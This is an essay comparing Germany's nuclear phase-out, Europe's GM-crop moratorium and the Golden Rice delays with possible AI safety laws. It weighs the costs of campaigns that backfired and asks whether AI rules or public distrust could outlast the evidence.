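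Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors in 2010. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant. About 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following days and weeks. Merkel took eight of the 17 reactors offline and by May had agreed to close all of them by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's nuclear shutdown mistake*.

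Germany's decades of campaigning are probably why it closed these reactors after Fukushima, while France and Britain kept theirs. The accident explains the timing of the closures. High construction costs can't explain why the reactors closed, because they were already built and were cheap to run.

### What did the German closures cost?

The best estimate of the phase-out's costs comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce in a given hour. Its inputs included demand, fuel prices, wind and solar supply, and grid limits. They then compared what happened with what the model predicted would have happened if the reactors had stayed open.

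Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. The closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures were worth it.

In an earlier working paper, Jarvis and colleagues (2020) gave a higher figure of $12 billion a year. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, this included the cost of 1,100 extra deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million.

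1,100 × $7.9 million = $8.7 billion, or about 72% of the total

The result therefore depends heavily on how many people die and on the value placed on a life. The working paper also counted only deaths in Germany, although air pollution crosses borders.

The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet (2026) gives larger estimates of 24,000 premature deaths, or 1,600 a year over 15 years, and 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide by March 2026. But WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023, while Jarvis and colleagues found that imports were also important. The carbon dioxide figure may also overstate the harm to the climate, because the EU limits total emissions from power plants, so higher German emissions can force other countries to emit less.

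Germans still argue about the decision to phase out nuclear power. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) reports that the head of the International Energy Agency called it a "historic mistake".

### Did the anti-nuclear movement backfire?

The German anti-nuclear movement fully achieved its goal of closing the country's reactors. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

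The 2011 closures probably backfired when judged by the movement's broader aim of protecting people's health and the environment. Germany could have closed its coal plants first. Campaigners who mainly cared about nuclear waste might reasonably disagree, since closing a reactor stops it from producing more waste.

The movement also had a benefit that the estimates leave out. In 2000 Germany's government, which included the Greens, guaranteed high prices for wind and solar power, and the resulting demand helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. But Germany could have subsidized wind and solar power without closing its reactors.

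The American anti-nuclear movement is harder to judge because so many reactors were in financial trouble anyway. But some of its allies misjudged the alternative to nuclear power. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* notes that many leading environmentalists in the 1970s preferred coal, at least as a "bridge fuel".

### How did Europe stop approving modified crops?

Scientists make a GM crop by changing its genes in the laboratory, often by adding one from another species. Most early GM crops could survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide, which helped farmers but offered shoppers little. The EU has required official approval for GM crops since 1990 (藤岡, 2007, *EC－バイテク産品（GMO）事件*).

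The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996. Earlier that year, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Greenpeace protested at ports, activists tore up trial crops, and newspapers warned of "Frankenstein food". By 1999 the large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

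The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. This was called a de facto moratorium because no law banned approvals. Campaigners very likely contributed to it, since they had made GM food a political issue, but mad cow disease had already damaged trust in food regulators.

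### The case at the World Trade Organization

On 13 May 2003 the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments, and Argentina soon joined them. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals for too long. It also found that several countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment, according to the WTO (2006).

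The ruling was narrower than its supporters had hoped. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the panel's interim report, points out that the panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU had resumed approving crops in 2004 under new rules, and it kept strict controls. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, but USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade office's page on the case, still lists the case as "Pending".

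European farmers still grow few GM crops. In 2015 the EU let each member country ban their cultivation, and more than half did. Yet Europe imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock.

The moratorium clearly led to the trade dispute, because the three governments complained about the moratorium itself. No AI safety law has yet led to a similar dispute.

### Did Europe's fears spread to Africa and Asia?

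According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, the United States told the panel that the EU's moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops too. The EU replied that it was defending every country's right to assess the risks of GM crops before allowing them.

Zambia is the best-known example. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, its government refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified (GM). Officials said they doubted it was safe to eat. They also worried that farmers would plant it and Zambia would then lose exports to Europe. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European governments, campaigners and export markets had kept GM crops out of much of Africa.

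In 2012 Kenya banned imports of GM food after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later because its results were inconclusive, but Kenya kept the ban until 2022.

Europe's example and its market probably affected countries that depended on selling it food, but they did not decide policy everywhere. South Africa began growing GM crops in the 1990s, and Bangladesh approved an insect-resistant GM aubergine in 2013, three years after India blocked one.

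### How much did campaigners delay Golden Rice?

White rice contains no detectable provitamin A, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and make infections more deadly. No known rice variety produces provitamin A in its grain, so breeders can't add it by crossing varieties, according to *Multiplying the efficiency and impact of biofortification through metabolic engineering*. In 1999 the scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added it through genetic engineering, creating what is called Golden Rice. Syngenta later acquired the rights to Golden Rice and donated them for use in poorer countries, according to *Enabling food system innovation*.

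In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. Farmers had harvested about 100 tonnes, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*, before opponents stopped them in court. On 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals halted commercial growing until safety, health and legal issues were settled, Pulta (2024) reports in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. The groups that won the ruling included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, according to *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (2024). PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local version, appealed to the Supreme Court.

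*From Golden Rice to Golden Diets* says that criticism "undoubtedly delayed" Golden Rice, and that distrust of earlier GM crops may have made approval harder. But technical problems also contributed to the 22-year wait. The first version contained too little provitamin A to be much use. A later one contained up to 37 parts per million of the relevant pigments, but this fell to between 3.5 and 10.9 when breeders crossed it with varieties that Asian farmers wanted. At those levels, 100 grams of uncooked rice could still supply 30–40% of a child's recommended vitamin A. The developers also had to replace one version after it produced poor harvests in trials. The researchers Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover have blamed such problems for most of the delay.

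In the best-known estimate of the harm, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. Their estimate relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that many people would have eaten it. *Enabling food system innovation* says it is still unclear how many people will plant, buy or eat the rice.

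Governments also had other ways to reduce vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, the share of young children with it fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, without Golden Rice. Supporters sometimes cite a figure of 266,000 deaths a year, which appears in *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, but it is not an estimate of how many people the rice would have saved.

The harm from the 2024 ruling is easier to attribute to campaigners, because farmers were already growing the rice. The harm may still be small, since 100 tonnes of rice could feed only about a thousand people for a year at 100 kilograms each.

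Supporters of GM crops lobby too. ISAAA, which promotes the crops, and the industry group CropLife Philippines held a two-day event for judges that autumn, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). The guests included representatives of the Supreme Court, which had received PhilRice's appeal.

### By whose aims did the campaign against GM crops backfire?

The European campaigners wanted to keep GM crops out of fields and shops, and they largely succeeded. Many of them also wanted to stop a few large companies from controlling the world's seeds, but strict approval rules probably made that problem worse. In a 2011 survey for the industry, the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. Monsanto could afford that, but most universities and small seed companies could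 not.

### Can AI rules get stuck on early fears?

Europe's GM rules stayed in force long after the knowledge behind them was out of date. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that a 2001 law on GM organisms also covered plants made by newer gene-editing methods, which can make small changes without adding genes from another species.

The EU finally loosened these rules on 17 June 2026. The EU will treat edited plants like conventional ones if their changes are limited and could have come from ordinary breeding, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries may ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't use the easier route, however small the change, so the law still reflects some of the fears of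 the 1990s. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers and consumers.

AI laws could get stuck in a similar way if they rely on a fixed threshold of computing power. The danger is small for laws like SB 53, because companies write their own safety plans and can update them. So far, legislators have been quick to weaken AI rules. Colorado replaced its law after two years, and the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act before they applied, but a treaty would be much harder to correct.

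American reactors had the opposite problem, because the rules kept changing during construction. Rule changes should matter less for AI, since having to change plans may set a developer back by months but could set a power company back by a decade.

### What would people use instead?

Germany's nuclear plant closures caused deaths because coal power replaced some of the lost electricity. Campaigners for an AI law should therefore work out how people will respond if it passes. If only one country banned advanced AI, less careful countries might do the work instead. A law that only requires safety reports carries much less of this risk, because companies can keep selling the same models.

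When Germany banned reactors, it had to replace electricity that people were already using, but nobody yet depends on superintelligence. If every country obeyed a ban on superintelligence, people could keep the AI they have but would lose whatever a safe superintelligence might have given them, such as new medicines. That loss could be very large.

### Could distrust of AI outlast the evidence?

The Kenyan ban and the Philippine ruling suggest that distrust can last long after scientists have found little reason for it. Warnings about extinction could likewise make people reject useful AI that has nothing to do with superintelligence, such as a program that detects cancer.

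But AI has an advantage with the public that early GM crops lacked. Many people use chatbots and can see some benefit to themselves, while few European shoppers gained anything from weedkiller-resistant soya.

A good safety record is also much weaker evidence for a new AI model than for a GM crop. A GM maize variety changes little from year to year, so years of safe use are good evidence about next year's crop. A new frontier model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so some distrust of it would be reasonable even if every earlier model had behaved well.

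### The price of a wrong delay

A reactor accident can kill thousands of people and make a region uninhabitable, but neither a reactor accident nor a GM crop can end humanity. If AI could, even a small reduction in that risk might justify a delay that does serious harm. As an example with invented numbers, if delaying AI by one year would cause a million deaths because new medicines arrive later, and extinction would kill eight billion people, the delay would save lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points.

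1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

On average, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller.

This calculation could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can measure a change in risk that small. It could also count against a restriction. If the delay let a careless developer take the lead and raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000, it would cause two million deaths on average, including those from the delay in new medicines. High stakes therefore do not excuse campaigners from showing that their proposal would reduce the danger, which the people who closed Germany's reactors before its coal plants never did.
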